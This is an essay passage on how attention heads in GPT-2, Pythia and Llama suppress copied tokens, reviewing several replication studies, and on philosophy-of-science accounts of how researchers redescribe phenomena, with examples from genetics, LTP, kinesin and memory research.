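McDougall and colleagues repeated the QK weights test on all 384 heads of GPT-2 Medium (24 layers of 16), checking whether a head that receives a pure prediction of a token gives its highest attention score to that same token. Two heads stood out. They were also among the three that pushed hardest against the right name in a separate measurement of each head's direct effect on IOI sentences. The weights test uses no text and does not treat names specially, so it does not favour heads that oppose the right answer in IOI. Together, these findings are the best evidence that another model contains heads like L10H7, though they are more limited than the evidence for L10H7 itself. The results cover what attracts the heads' attention and what the heads write on one kind of sentence, but not what they do on ordinary text.

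*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, by Merullo and colleagues, describes a negative head in GPT-2 Medium that helps the model on IOI sentences by lowering the logit of the wrong name. L10H7 also lowers the logit of the name it attends to, but this hurts its model's performance on the task. A copy suppression head could behave like the one in GPT-2 Medium if earlier layers favoured "John", although a head could also attend to the repeated name for some other reason. Either way, the sign of a head's contribution depends on the model and the task, and a search for heads that hurt performance would miss this one.

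*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, by Elhelo and Geva, describes a method for identifying what attention heads do from their weights. The method classed both negative heads in GPT-2 small as suppressing names, which agrees with the 2022 label but is narrower than the 2023 description. This is because it scores heads only for relations that researchers supply in advance. Given a list of names, it can find that a head suppresses names, but not that the head also suppresses other words, such as "Adobe", unless someone thinks to test them.

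Unlike GPT-2 small, the Pythia models have untied embeddings and were trained without dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training. Dropout was a plausible cause of self-repair, since it could teach later layers to cope with missing input. But copy suppression also occurs in Pythia, though more weakly, so it doesn't require dropout.

Pythia's developers also released copies of the models saved during training, which researchers can use to run the tests that McDougall and colleagues proposed for their theories of the heads' origin. Dahiya and Blondin found that harmful copying came before suppression in three Pythia models. This fits the theory of naive copying, but almost any theory would predict the same order, because a head that responds to copied predictions can't act until the model makes some. Separating the theories would require knowing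 whether suppression develops sooner or more strongly in models that copy more. The three models are also further cases in which training produced a suppressing head, although they aren't fully independent, since the Pythia models learned from the same text in the same order.

The largest models in the original study were Llama-2 7B and 13B, which have 1,024 and 1,600 heads. McDougall and colleagues found one head in each, L26H28 in the smaller model and L30H24 in the larger, that lowered the logits of copied tokens both on OpenWebText and on repeated random sequences. The effects were much smaller than in GPT-2 small, though logits from different models are not on a common scale. The researchers suggest that models with more heads spread the behaviour over more of them, which is plausible.

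The effects in Llama-2 were even smaller on IOI sentences, and the heads did not divide into some that raised the model's score for the right name and others that lowered it. McDougall and colleagues think Llama-2 may do the task differently, perhaps without attending directly back to the name. If so, the result is weak evidence about copy suppression, because earlier components may not have promoted "Mary" by the time a suppressing head runs.

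### A false statement in the context

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can repeat "Google" from the context or answer "Apple" from what it learned in training. The team built 10,000 of these prompts each for GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, using CounterFact, a public dataset that gives each statement a true and a false ending. GPT-2 small ranked the false word above the true one on 96% of its prompts.

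Ortu and colleagues compared how much each head added to the logits of the two words. Several heads in the later layers strongly favoured "Google", while L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 33% and 37% of the total effect in the opposite direction. To the team's surprise, both attended mainly to "Google", although heads that favour the truth might be expected to look up the fact about the iPhone. They lowered the logit of "Google" more than any other head did, and they did not promote "Apple". Copy suppression predicts this behaviour, which appeared on prompts that the team wrote for another purpose.

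Removing the two heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. The researchers then strengthened the heads by multiplying one attention weight in each, the weight from the last token to "Google", by a factor α. They did this after the softmax, so the head's attention to other tokens stayed the same. If s is the position of "Google", the head's output becomes

h′(d) = h(d) + (α − 1) · A(d,s) · W_OV · x(s).

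With α = 1 nothing changes, and with α = 0 the head's attention to "Google" adds nothing to its output. Suppose a head normally lowers the logit of "Google" by 1 by attending to it. With α = 5 it lowers the logit by 5. If the head doesn't change the logit of "Apple", this divides the odds of "Google" against "Apple" by a further exp(4), or about 55.

Ortu and colleagues tried multiplying attention weights by 2, 5, 10 and 100 and found that 5 worked best. In GPT-2 small, changing two of 33,264 attention weights raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three weights, in L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8, raised it from 30% to 50%.

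Three teams repeated the study in 2025. Maria Heuss of the University of Amsterdam co-wrote all three papers, so the replications are not fully independent. All three confirmed that a few heads in the later layers of GPT-2 small largely determine which word the model produces. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both the plain form and other wordings, such as "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." The table gives the percentage of 10,000 prompts on which GPT-2 small produced the true word.

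| First sentence | Second sentence | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 0.7% | 4.1% | 13.8% | 50.3% | 52.7% | 0.7% |
| "Consider" | Plain | 5.1% | 21.9% | 49.0% | 76.5% | 54.3% | 0.1% |
| "Consider" | "Consider" | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 29.0% | 44.8% | 0.6% |

Strengthening the heads helps in every row, so the effect does not depend on one sentence pattern. When both sentences have the same form, the model copies more readily, and the heads must be strengthened more to stop it. When the team strengthened randomly chosen heads in the same layers by factors of up to 10, the model mostly kept repeating the false word, so the effect is specific to the original heads.

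In the second row, the share of true answers also drops from 76.5% to 54.3% between α = 5 and α = 10, so on at least 2,224 prompts the model switched from the true word to something else. Lowering the logit of "Google" alone can't cause that. The heads may also be writing other things, which would fit the earlier result that L10H7 loses almost a fifth of its effect when researchers keep only its push against the attended token. Or later layers may work badly when they receive an output far larger than any they received in training.

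### True statements and false ones

Ortu and colleagues described the two heads as supporting the model's factual mechanism. The heads may detect that "Google" is wrong and suppress it for that reason. Or they may suppress whatever the model is about to copy, which favours the true answer only because the copied word in these prompts is always false.

Campregher and colleagues tested this by replacing each false word with the true one, so that a prompt read "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads suppress only what contradicts the facts the model has learned, strengthening them should have little effect on these prompts. If they suppress copying in general, strengthening them should reduce the share of correct answers. That share fell steadily as α increased. In GPT-2 small it was below 90% at α = 5 and below 70% at α = 10. In Pythia-6.9B it was below 70% at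 α = 10, and the wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

The decline shows that the heads also attend to true words, because multiplying an attention weight of zero would change nothing. It doesn't show how much they attend to true words compared with false ones, since a head that gave "Apple" half as much attention as "Google" would still cause a decline at α = 10. Comparing the attention weights in the unmodified model would test more directly whether the heads treat true and false words differently.

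The damage was also smaller than on the false statements, where a fivefold increase moved the model away from the copied word on almost half of all prompts. A simpler explanation than weaker suppression is that when the statement is true, the context and the model's own memory both support "Apple", so it starts with a bigger lead and the same amount of suppression overturns it less often.

Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, conclude that the heads in GPT-2 are "copy regulators", which penalise the copying of false information and reward the copying of true information. Their conclusion agrees with Campregher and colleagues about false information but contradicts them about true information.

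The weights support Campregher and colleagues' account, at least for L10H7. Its OV circuit strongly lowers a token's own logit for most of the vocabulary, so it usually can't promote a true word by attending to it. It could still help the model copy a true word indirectly. Many of the CounterFact prompts contain the answer in the subject, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". If the head lowers the logit of a false company name, the model is more likely to predict "Microsoft", which it can copy from the product's name. Both teams could then be right about what they observed, but calling the heads regulators suggests that they distinguish true from false, and the test with true statements gives no evidence that they do.

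Wiegman and colleagues also found that strengthening several heads at once had a synergistic effect on factual accuracy, and that weakening the heads that copy increased it further. L11H10 has less to suppress once L10H7 has acted, so the two negative heads partly duplicate each other's work. Such heads can still have a synergistic effect on accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which word comes first. If "Google" leads by 6 logits and each of two heads takes off 4, neither head changes the answer alone, but together they do. They would still change it if the second head took off only 3 after the first had acted.

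Prompts that repeat a sentence have another weakness. They can't distinguish copy suppression from true anti-induction, in which a head responds to the repeated words before "Google". Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, ran an experiment that separates the two, though they had a different purpose. They turned the second sentence into a question: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". They kept only prompts on which the intact model gave either the true or the false word, then strengthened L10H7 and L11H10 fivefold. (The paper calls this an ablation, although it makes the heads stronger.)

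| GPT-2 small | True word | False word | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence, intact model | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Repeated sentence, heads strengthened | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question, intact model | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question, heads strengthened | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

The question prompt ends with a colon, and the only earlier colon comes before "iPhone". A head that matched repeated text would therefore suppress "iPhone", not "Google". Yet strengthening the two heads almost eliminated the false word, "Google", so they must already have been attending to it.

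The last row also counts against the idea that these heads retrieve facts. The model stopped giving the false word on about 2,000 prompts, but the number of true answers rose by only 593. Dotsinski and colleagues report that true words made up 94% of the answers after strengthening, but this excludes the 1,403 prompts on which the model produced neither word. Including those prompts lowers the share to 64%.

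The evidence for the three Pythia heads is less complete. They attend to the copied word and lower its logit, even when the word is correct, which shows the suppression step. It is still unclear whether they attend to the word because earlier layers predict it. Researchers could test this by removing the heads that promote "Google" and checking whether that attention falls.

### Where the true answers come from

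When suppression works, the model outputs its next choice, which depends on the prompt. Campregher and colleagues found that the subject contained the true answer in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts. With the heads at α = 10, GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others, where 45% of its answers were neither the true nor the false word. About five in six of its true answers therefore came from prompts that contained them. Much of GPT-2 small's apparent recall could have been copying from the subject.

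Pythia-6.9B depended less on having the answer in the prompt. Only 29% of its prompts contained the answer, and on the rest, strengthening the heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%. Campregher and colleagues suggest that the larger model has learned more facts, so it more often has a true answer available when the false one becomes less likely.

Dotsinski and colleagues found a second fault in the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only prompts that the model completes correctly when no false statement comes first, but GPT-2 small met this condition on just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, compared with 9,137 for Pythia. GPT-2 small did not reliably produce the fact on the other prompts, so there was no clear contest between the fact and the context. This fault does not explain why strengthening the heads raised the share of true answers to only about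 50%, because on a corrected set of 6,098 prompts the same change raised it from 5% to only 46%.

The same team sorted the original GPT-2 prompts into 26 subject categories. Two of them, "Autos and Vehicles" and "Computers and Electronics", contained more than half of the prompts. After the team strengthened the heads, true answers outnumbered false ones in those two categories and in "Internet and Telecom", but false answers remained more common in all the others. In a second dataset, MQuAKE, most categories improved only slightly, although just 228 prompts remained after filtering.

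Dotsinski and colleagues infer from this that different domains activate different heads. The results for hinted prompts suggest another explanation. Questions about cars and computers mostly ask who made a product, and the answer is often the first word of the product's name, as in "Honda Aviator". Questions about films and celebrities rarely contain their answers. The heads could lower the false word's logit equally in both groups and still change the model's answer less often where the true word has less support. Dotsinski and colleagues accept that they have not separated these explanations. Comparing how much the heads lower the false word's logit in each domain, using only prompts without hints, would separate them.

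The opening word of the prompt also affected the results. With the heads strengthened, GPT-2 small gave the true word in 50% of cases after "Validate" but in only 31% after "Review". Campregher and colleagues tried other openings, including "Repeat", "New fact" and "Pretend the following is true", and found that the important heads varied somewhat in strength but kept favouring the same answer. In both studies, wording changed the size of the effect but not its direction.

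### Specialisation in larger models

The repeat studies seem to disagree about larger models because they define specialisation differently. Campregher and colleagues call a head specialised if its effect depends on the kind of answer, and they report more such heads in Pythia-6.9B than in GPT-2 small. Dotsinski and colleagues ask whether a few heads account for most of the behaviour, and they report greatly reduced specialisation in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024.

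In GPT-2 small, the most influential heads varied in strength between categories, but each contributed substantially and always favoured the same side. The category of the answer mattered much more than the category of the subject. In Pythia-6.9B, some heads had a large effect on one kind of answer and almost none on another. One of these was L20H18, the head that most favours true answers overall. When the team broke down its OV matrix into its main directions, many of the associated tokens related to places and languages.

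Another Pythia head, L24H5, favoured the false word when the answer was a location and the true word when it was a language. Its effect averaged only 0.03 logits over the whole dataset, but had a standard deviation of 0.78 across prompts. This head does not fit the description of L10H7. It may suppress some kinds of words and copy others, or do something unrelated to copying.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found one head, L27H20, that strongly supported the false word, while many heads together supported the true one. Switching off L27H20, or strengthening the two heads that most supported the true word, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. These results are consistent with the weak heads that McDougall and colleagues found in Llama-2, and with the idea that larger models spread the behaviour over more heads.

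Both teams used the logit lens on individual heads in the Llama models, so both may have missed the same things. In Llama 3.1, it showed almost no activity in the first 15 layers and attributed about half of the final logits to the last layer alone. Dotsinski and colleagues can't tell whether the computation is that spread out or the logit lens fails to detect the heads responsible.

The Pythia results suggest that suppression in larger models may depend on the kind of word. If so, the effect of a head like L24H5 will almost disappear in an average over all prompts. Dotsinski and colleagues used such an average to choose which Llama heads to modify. They analysed categories separately only in GPT-2 small, where the influential heads are easiest to find. Campregher and colleagues compared two models from different families, and they say that confirming a trend with size would require testing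 several sizes from the same family.

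## How the search for a mechanism can change what is being explained

Researchers first described head L10H7 as opposing the right name and, within a year, as suppressing copied words. Philosophers of science have examined other cases in which researchers redescribed a phenomenon while still investigating it. They disagree about what justifies this, and in particular about whether discovering the mechanism is enough.

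### From visible traits to enzymes

Scientists usually identify a phenomenon before they look for its mechanism, but the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson think the search can also lead scientists to redefine the phenomenon. They call this reconstituting the phenomenon, and their book *Discovering Complexity* (1993) has a chapter on it called "Reconstituting the Phenomena". As Colaço (2020) reports in *Recharacterizing scientific phenomena*, they hold that "our conception of what needs explaining" depends partly on the explanations and models that scientists develop.

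Their example comes from genetics. Early geneticists tried to explain visible traits, such as the colour of a fly's eyes, by single genes. This often failed because most visible traits depend on many genes. For instance, a cell makes eye pigment through a series of chemical reactions, each of which needs a different enzyme (a protein that speeds up a reaction). A fault in the gene for any of these enzymes can change the colour, so no single gene explains it.

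In 1941 George Beadle and Edward Tatum published a method for producing mutants of the mould *Neurospora crassa* with special nutritional needs. The work became famous for supporting the idea that each gene is responsible for one enzyme. Strauss (2016), in *Biochemical Genetics and Molecular Biology*, thinks this reputation misunderstands the work's significance, because much of its value was in the general method it gave other researchers.

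By the middle of the twentieth century, geneticists studying what a single gene does had largely turned from visible traits to enzymes. They could still speak of a "Mendelian trait", but the term now referred to something inside the cell. They kept the idea that one gene has one effect by changing what counted as the effect.

### Choosing an effect to suit a cause

Kronfeldner, in *Reconstituting Phenomena*, sees the step from traits to enzymes as a way of coping with effects that have too many causes. Researchers keep the cause that interests them, such as a gene, and look for an effect that it explains better. Kronfeldner quotes the geneticist David Goldstein on what happens otherwise: "In pointing at everything, geneticists would point at nothing." Geneticists moved from the whole trait to something closer to the gene. Researchers have done the same with schizophrenia by studying endophenotypes,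 which are narrower characteristics that contribute to it, such as how a person's eyes move.

Philosophers had already discussed moving down. Kronfeldner adds moving up to a more abstract description, in which researchers switch from explaining a trait to explaining a difference between groups. Her example is body height. The numbers below are invented but follow the pattern she describes.

| Average height | Women | Men | Difference |
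|---|---|---|---|
| 15th century, poor nutrition | 155 cm | 167 cm | 12 cm |
| 21st century, good nutrition | 165 cm | 177 cm | 12 cm |
| Change | 10 cm | 10 cm | |

As a formula, average height is

h = 155 + 12m + 10n,

where m is 1 for men and 0 for women, and n is 1 for good nutrition and 0 for poor. A complete explanation of why men today average 177 cm has to mention both sex and nutrition. But the difference between men and women is 12 cm whatever they eat, and the difference between the two periods is 10 cm for both sexes. Someone who asks only why men are taller than women can ignore nutrition. Someone who asks only why people are taller than they used to be can ignore genes.

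Kronfeldner finds this move in Francis Fukuyama's book *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). Fukuyama accepts that better nutrition has made people taller since the Middle Ages, then says that heredity produces the average height difference between men and women. The two claims are compatible because they explain different things, but a reader can easily miss that the question has changed. A cultural anthropologist could do the opposite and explain the change over time without mentioning genes.

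The trick works perfectly only if the two causes don't interact, and Kronfeldner says her example is idealised. Suppose good nutrition adds 3 cm more to men's height than to women's. The formula then gains a term, +3mn, and the difference between the sexes is 12 cm with poor nutrition but 15 cm with good nutrition, so nutrition matters to both questions. We also can no longer say how much of a height difference is due to each cause. A well-nourished man would be 25 cm taller than a poorly nourished woman, and sex would account for either 12 or 15 of those centimetres, depending on whether we count sex or nutrition first.

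The philosopher Helen Longino doubts that researchers can integrate such partial perspectives, because she thinks they would have to work out how much each cause contributes. Kronfeldner thinks this standard is too strict. Researchers can combine what they know about how genes affect one difference with what they know about how nutrition affects another, and this may be all they need. For example, knowing that people catch malaria from mosquito bites is enough to prevent it, although producing the disease would require knowing all the other conditions as well.

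Kronfeldner compares scientists who adapt their question in this way to an archer in a Jewish parable, who shoots first and then paints a target around the arrow. She mostly defends the practice, since partial knowledge is still knowledge. But an archer who paints the target afterwards can't miss, so his perfect score doesn't measure his aim. Researchers who redefine an effect to suit their preferred cause avoid this problem only if the new claim could turn out to be false. The idea that each gene is responsible for one enzyme met this requirement because it applied to every gene, and biologists later found that some enzymes need several genes and some genes produce no enzyme.

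### Two mechanisms behind one phenomenon

Researchers may also want to redefine a phenomenon when they find it has more than one mechanism. The philosopher Carl Craver calls it a "lumping error" to treat the effects of several separate mechanisms as one phenomenon, and he thinks researchers who discover this error should split the phenomenon. The standard example is the patient H.M., who could not form new memories of events after surgeons removed his hippocampus. He could still learn new skills, although he had no memory of learning them. On Craver's reading, the case showed that memory for events and memory for skills have different mechanisms and are therefore different phenomena.

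Colaço disagrees. He starts from Craver and Lindley Darden's account of how to describe a phenomenon. The description lists the features that occur together and the conditions under which they occur, including those that bring the phenomenon about and those that prevent it. It leaves out the mechanism, so researchers can learn a great deal about the mechanism without learning whether their description is right. In H.M.'s case, Colaço thinks researchers separated the two kinds of memory because they could tell the phenomena apart before anyone had explained either.

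His own case study is long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in how strongly one group of neurons responds to another. Terje Lømo reported it in 1966, after stimulating neurons in the hippocampus of anaesthetised rabbits with a rapid series of electrical pulses. For minutes afterwards, the receiving neurons responded more strongly and more quickly. Lømo and Tim Bliss later measured how much stimulation the effect required, and found no sign that the electrode's placement caused it. Bliss and Tony Gardner-Medwin then produced LTP in unanaesthetised rabbits, so researchers widened its description to include roughly normal conditions in a living animal. Nobody was yet trying to explain LTP, so the search for a mechanism did not prompt this revision.

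From the late 1970s, researchers worked out what happens in the hippocampus during LTP. The stimulated neurons release glutamate, which activates NMDA receptors on the receiving neurons. This starts a chain of reactions that brings in more of another type of receptor, AMPA, and strengthens the response. If the stimulation continues, the receiving cell also starts making new AMPA receptors. LTP therefore seemed to have an early and a late phase with different mechanisms. Researchers also found potentiation in other parts of the nervous system, some of which did not involve the NMDA receptor.

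If a difference in mechanism were enough to split LTP, researchers should have done so after either finding. Colaço points out that they instead went back to the laboratory to compare what triggers potentiation in each case, how strong it is and how long it lasts. In 1993 Bliss and Graham Collingridge distinguished between phases only tentatively. Emily Huang argued in 1998 that the phases need different stimulation and last for different lengths of time. In 2018 Bliss and colleagues rejected duration as the test, because the early phase varies in length, but proposed that the timing and perhaps the strength of the stimulation determine which forms occur. They used this description of LTP to suggest why earlier studies of its mechanism had produced conflicting results, rather than revising the description to fit the mechanism.

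Researchers agree more about the other parts of the nervous system. Robert Malenka and Mark Bear wrote in 2004 that LTP is clearly not a single phenomenon, and recommended that researchers specify which synapses (connections between neurons) they are studying and how they trigger the effect. Later work found that the stimulation that triggers LTP through the NMDA receptor can prevent other forms of potentiation. This is direct evidence against a single description, which can't list the same condition as both producing the effect and blocking it.

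### When an explanation justifies a new description

Colaço's argument has five steps.

1. Researchers describe a phenomenon partly so that they can predict it, control it and build theories about its effects. For these purposes they need to know its features and conditions.
2. They should reject the description if the listed conditions produce different features, or if the features occur under conditions that conflict with the listed ones.
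3. Finding two mechanisms is not evidence of either kind, because different mechanisms can respond to the same conditions and produce the same result.
4. Different mechanisms might nevertheless respond to different causes or have different effects. Finding them is therefore a reason to suspend judgement about the description and test it again.
5. A new description has to list different features or conditions, and the fact that there are two mechanisms doesn't tell researchers what to list.

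Alarm clocks illustrate the third step. A shopkeeper who learns that half of his clocks are clockwork and half are electronic has no evidence that they ring at different times, although he might want to check. The fourth step relies on a distinction between rejecting a claim and suspending judgement about it, which Colaço takes from the philosopher Jane Friedman. Researchers who reject a description look for a replacement, whereas those who suspend judgement do more experiments on the existing one.

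An explanation can therefore justify a new description only if researchers can infer the phenomenon's features or conditions from it. For example, they might study one of the mechanisms separately and find that it can't start under the conditions listed in the description. Colaço accepts that this would justify a new description, but he thinks it is uncommon, because studies of a mechanism often don't establish how its inputs and outputs relate to the conditions and features in the description.

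Colaço considers the objection that every phenomenon has its own mechanism, so two mechanisms must mean two phenomena. He replies that this rule would make researchers separate cases with the same causes and effects, which would help with neither theory nor control. Craver suggests that human perspective plays a part in deciding which mechanisms are different enough to matter. Colaço agrees that conventions play a part, but says that the conventions for describing a phenomenon need not be the same as those for explaining it.

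A stronger objection starts from Colaço's own view that a description of a phenomenon includes the conditions that prevent it. On this view, a difference in mechanism will often imply a difference in description. For example, if potentiation depends on the NMDA receptor at one synapse but not at another, researchers could infer that a drug blocking this receptor should prevent potentiation only at the first. Similar inferences are possible for most pairs of mechanisms, since there is usually some way to interfere with one without affecting the other. The exception that Colaço allows could therefore cover many cases.

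He could answer that a description doesn't have to list everything that could stop a phenomenon. Killing the neuron would also stop LTP, and nobody lists that. But then what belongs in the description depends on the researchers' aims, and someone developing a drug will care more about the receptor than someone with a general theory of memory. He could also answer that researchers still have to try the drug, because a different receptor might take over when the first one is blocked, as backup heads do in GPT-2 small. This second answer seems right, and it preserves the main point of the argument. Knowledge of a mechanism can suggest exactly how a description should change, but the suggestion is a prediction until someone tests it.

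### How kinesin walks

The early experiments on LTP led to small changes in how it was described, without any help from an explanation. Research on kinesin led to a much larger change, also without that help. Kinesin is a protein that carries cargo around cells by moving along thin tubes called microtubules. It has two "heads", which bind to the microtubule and use a chemical fuel called ATP.

In 1989 Jonathon Howard, James Hudspeth and Ronald Vale developed a way to study the movement of a single kinesin molecule. They fixed kinesin to glass with its heads pointing up and watched microtubules glide across it. With very little kinesin on the glass, each moving microtubule swivelled around one fixed point and drifted away when its rear end reached that point. They concluded that the fixed point was a single kinesin molecule. Because one molecule could move a microtubule several micrometres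 without letting go, they suggested that its two heads work hand over hand, with one always attached.

For more than ten years, "hand-over-hand" meant that kinesin keeps at least one head on the track and that its heads coordinate their activity. Experiments supported both claims. For example, normal kinesin travelled an average of 600 nanometres each time it met a microtubule, while versions with one head showed no detectable movement. But several ways of walking fitted this description, including an inchworm walk, in which the same head always leads and the other catches up.

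Researchers knew that the molecule advances about 8 nanometres at a time, but different walks could produce that step. The midpoint between the two heads moves 8 nanometres whether one head swings 16 nanometres past the other or both move forward 8. Researchers therefore had to argue for one walk or another indirectly, from what other fields had found about the molecule's size and the places where it can bind.

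In one version of the hand-over-hand walk, the two heads are equivalent and make the same movements. Howard noticed in 1996 that the molecule would then have to turn in the same direction with every step, gradually twisting whatever it is carrying. Six years later, Hua and colleagues tested this using kinesin with a stiff neck, so that any turning would pass to the microtubule and rotate it by 180 degrees at each step. The microtubules did not rotate, and Hua and colleagues concluded that kinesin probably moves like an inchworm.

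Their experiment ruled out only a symmetric walk, in which every step is the same. In an asymmetric hand-over-hand walk, alternate steps differ in a way that cancels the rotation. Hua and colleagues thought this implausible, but in the next two years other teams found good evidence for it. Kinesin's alternate steps differed in timing even when its two heads were identical. Another team attached a fluorescent dye to one head and saw that head move 16 nanometres and then pause, presumably while the other head moved.

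| Type of walk | Rotates the microtubule | Movement of each head | Limps with identical heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric hand-over-hand | Yes | 16 nm | No |
| Asymmetric hand-over-hand | No | 16 nm | Yes |
| Inchworm | No | 8 nm | No |

Biologists said that kinesin walks hand over hand both before and after this episode, but the meaning changed. Before 2002, an inchworm walk counted as a kind of hand-over-hand walk because it satisfied both parts of the definition, but afterwards it was the main alternative. The new criteria gave researchers a reason to look for the limp, although they had already had the instruments to detect it for more than a decade.

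The search for a mechanism had little to do with this. Biologists were also trying to find out how the molecule converts chemical energy into steps, but the experiments on its walk did not rely on the answer. Hua and colleagues mentioned only in passing a structural study from 2000 that had given some support to an asymmetric walk. The case is a good counterexample to the idea that researchers reconstitute phenomena only in response to explanations. The separation isn't perfect, because Howard's reasoning about rotation began by assuming that the molecule's two heads are equivalent, and a structural claim like that could just as well be part of an explanation.

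### Starting from a part or an instrument

The researchers who studied kinesin already knew that it moved. Other investigations begin with no particular phenomenon to explain, and scientists start from a part they can record from or an instrument they can use. Philosophers and historians of science call this exploratory experimentation. The experimenter varies the conditions and looks for regularities without a theory that predicts what will appear.

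Colaço's dissertation, *An Investigation of Scientific Phenomena* (2019), examines how researchers search for phenomena in this way. They explore a system with theories and methods they already have. Colaço treats their findings as defeasible evidence, which later findings can overturn, so a description that comes out of exploration has to be tested like any other.

Place cells are a well-known example from neuroscience. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported recordings from single neurons in the hippocampus of freely moving rats. Some of the neurons became active when the rat was in one part of its surroundings, now called the cell's place field. People already knew that rats can find their way around, but they could not have discovered place fields just by watching rats, because seeing the pattern requires recording both the cell's activity and the rat's position.

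Later research extended and corrected the description. Scientists found place cells in bats, monkeys and humans. They also found that a place cell can suddenly change its firing pattern when something in the environment, such as the smell, changes, so a cell isn't tied permanently to one place. Researchers could revise their account of what these cells do without first agreeing on how the cells contribute to navigation or memory.

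Philosophers of mechanism can accommodate such cases because they think of mechanisms as nested. Scientists who study receptors try to explain long-term potentiation (LTP), while those who study how the hippocampus maps an animal's surroundings use LTP as part of their explanation. That map is in turn part of the explanation of how a mouse finds its way through a water maze. What a part of a mechanism does can therefore be a phenomenon to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal that a phenomenon is an object or system engaged in some process, event or state. Its examples of objects are a cell and an ion channel, both parts of larger systems.

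The order was reversed for boundary cells, which researchers predicted before they found them. O'Keefe and Neil Burgess noticed that place fields change in a regular way when the animal's enclosure changes shape or size. A cell that fired in the north-east corner of a rectangular box might still fire in the north-east corner after the box doubled in size. To explain this, they and their groups developed a model in which place cells receive input that depends on the geometry of the surroundings. The model implied that some cells should respond to a wall or other boundary at a particular distance and direction. Scientists later found such cells in several regions of the hippocampal formation.

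Boundary cells illustrate the kind of inference that Colaço's argument requires. A model built to explain one phenomenon implied the features of another, and the conditions under which it would occur, in enough detail for researchers to know what to look for. There was no such model for place cells, so researchers had to get both the description and the evidence for it from the recordings.

### Objects that researchers cannot yet describe

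Feest (2017), in *Phenomena and Objects of Research in the Cognitive and Behavioral Sciences*, argues that much experimental work in psychology tries to find out what the object of study is like, and that explanation comes later. Feest therefore thinks philosophers of mechanism have a misleading picture of ordinary research, in which scientists can already describe a phenomenon and have yet to find its mechanism.

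Her main example is working memory, which holds information for a short time. In 1956 George Miller estimated its capacity at seven items, plus or minus two. Nelson Cowan argued in 2000 that it is four, plus or minus one. The two figures can't be compared without deciding what counts as an item, because people combine items into larger units, a process psychologists call chunking. Someone who correctly repeats a list of 12 letters may have stored 12 separate letters, six pairs, or four familiar three-letter abbreviations. Cowan tried to identify the chunks people had stored, but critics replied that he was relying on a particular theory of what a chunk is.

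This dispute is about a basic fact about working memory, not a discovery about its mechanism. Feest calls such objects of research "epistemically blurry" because scientists don't yet know where their boundaries lie, and may eventually decide that a term like "memory" does not refer to a single kind of thing.

Feest also objects that mechanists use the word "phenomenon" in two senses. Craver and Darden apply it both to spatial memory and to narrower things, such as the acquisition, storage and retrieval of spatial memories. When Craver says that the navigation of mice is the phenomenon of spatial memory, it isn't clear whether scientists are meant to explain the behaviour of mice in a maze, mice in general or people. Feest would keep "phenomenon" for a repeatable regularity, such as the chunking effect, and call the larger subject an object of research, which may include several phenomena.

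On this view, scientists usually study how mice behave in mazes to learn about spatial memory, not to explain the behaviour itself. For instance, they use the behaviour as evidence about whether an animal's mental map is accurate or whether it represents the surroundings from a particular viewpoint. Craver and Darden do describe researchers moving back and forth between a behaviour and its mechanism and correcting their account of each. Feest thinks this description is sensible but covers only a small part of what scientists do when they investigate memory.

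The distinction matters for effects that occur only in experiments. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that many phenomena exist only under the special conditions that experimenters create. Bogen and Woodward replied that he was describing data, and that real phenomena exist independently of any experiment. Feest takes a position between them: she counts a stable, repeatable experimental effect as a phenomenon, but places phenomena on a scale from those confined to one set-up to those that occur in many contexts.

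Feest (2011), in *What exactly is stabilized when phenomena are stabilized?*, had already distinguished regularities on the surface of the data from the hidden regularities they indicate. She argued that scientists can't establish either kind on its own, only the fit between the two. Research on kinesin shows why. Until 2002, biologists could imagine several hidden ways kinesin might walk that would all look the same in their experiments. They made progress once they had worked out what observable sign each would produce, such as a rotating microtubule or a limp.

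Feest does not deny that scientists ultimately want explanations, so a mechanist could accept most of her criticism. Her argument is limited to the cognitive and behavioural sciences, and it is most convincing for broad subjects such as memory. But the same uncertainty can affect much narrower subjects. Kinesin's walk is one movement of a single molecule, and biologists needed about fifteen years to describe it.

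Her account also shows a risk in using an effect to study something larger. Psychologists can use chunking to measure working memory only if they assume that chunking is part of how working memory operates. They may have good reasons for this assumption, and they can revise it later, but if it is wrong, repeating the experiment will not reveal the mistake, because every repetition depends on the same assumption.

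## What was discovered: a behaviour of the model, a role of a part, or a result of the method

McDougall and colleagues discovered copy suppression in 2023 while trying to explain the two negative heads. Wang and colleagues had come across these heads a year earlier while trying to explain a task. Earlier studies had found heads that systematically favoured wrong answers, but nobody knew why training would produce them. McDougall's team proposed copy suppression as the explanation.

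Copy suppression therefore began as an explanation and then had to be explained itself. In the section "Negative Heads Copy Suppress", the researchers describe the pattern on ordinary text, and in "How Negative Heads Copy Suppress", they look for its workings in the head's weights. Philosophers of mechanism describe this same move from phenomenon to mechanism. The unusual step came earlier, when the researchers found the phenomenon by asking what a known part was doing.

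### From an attention head to a motif

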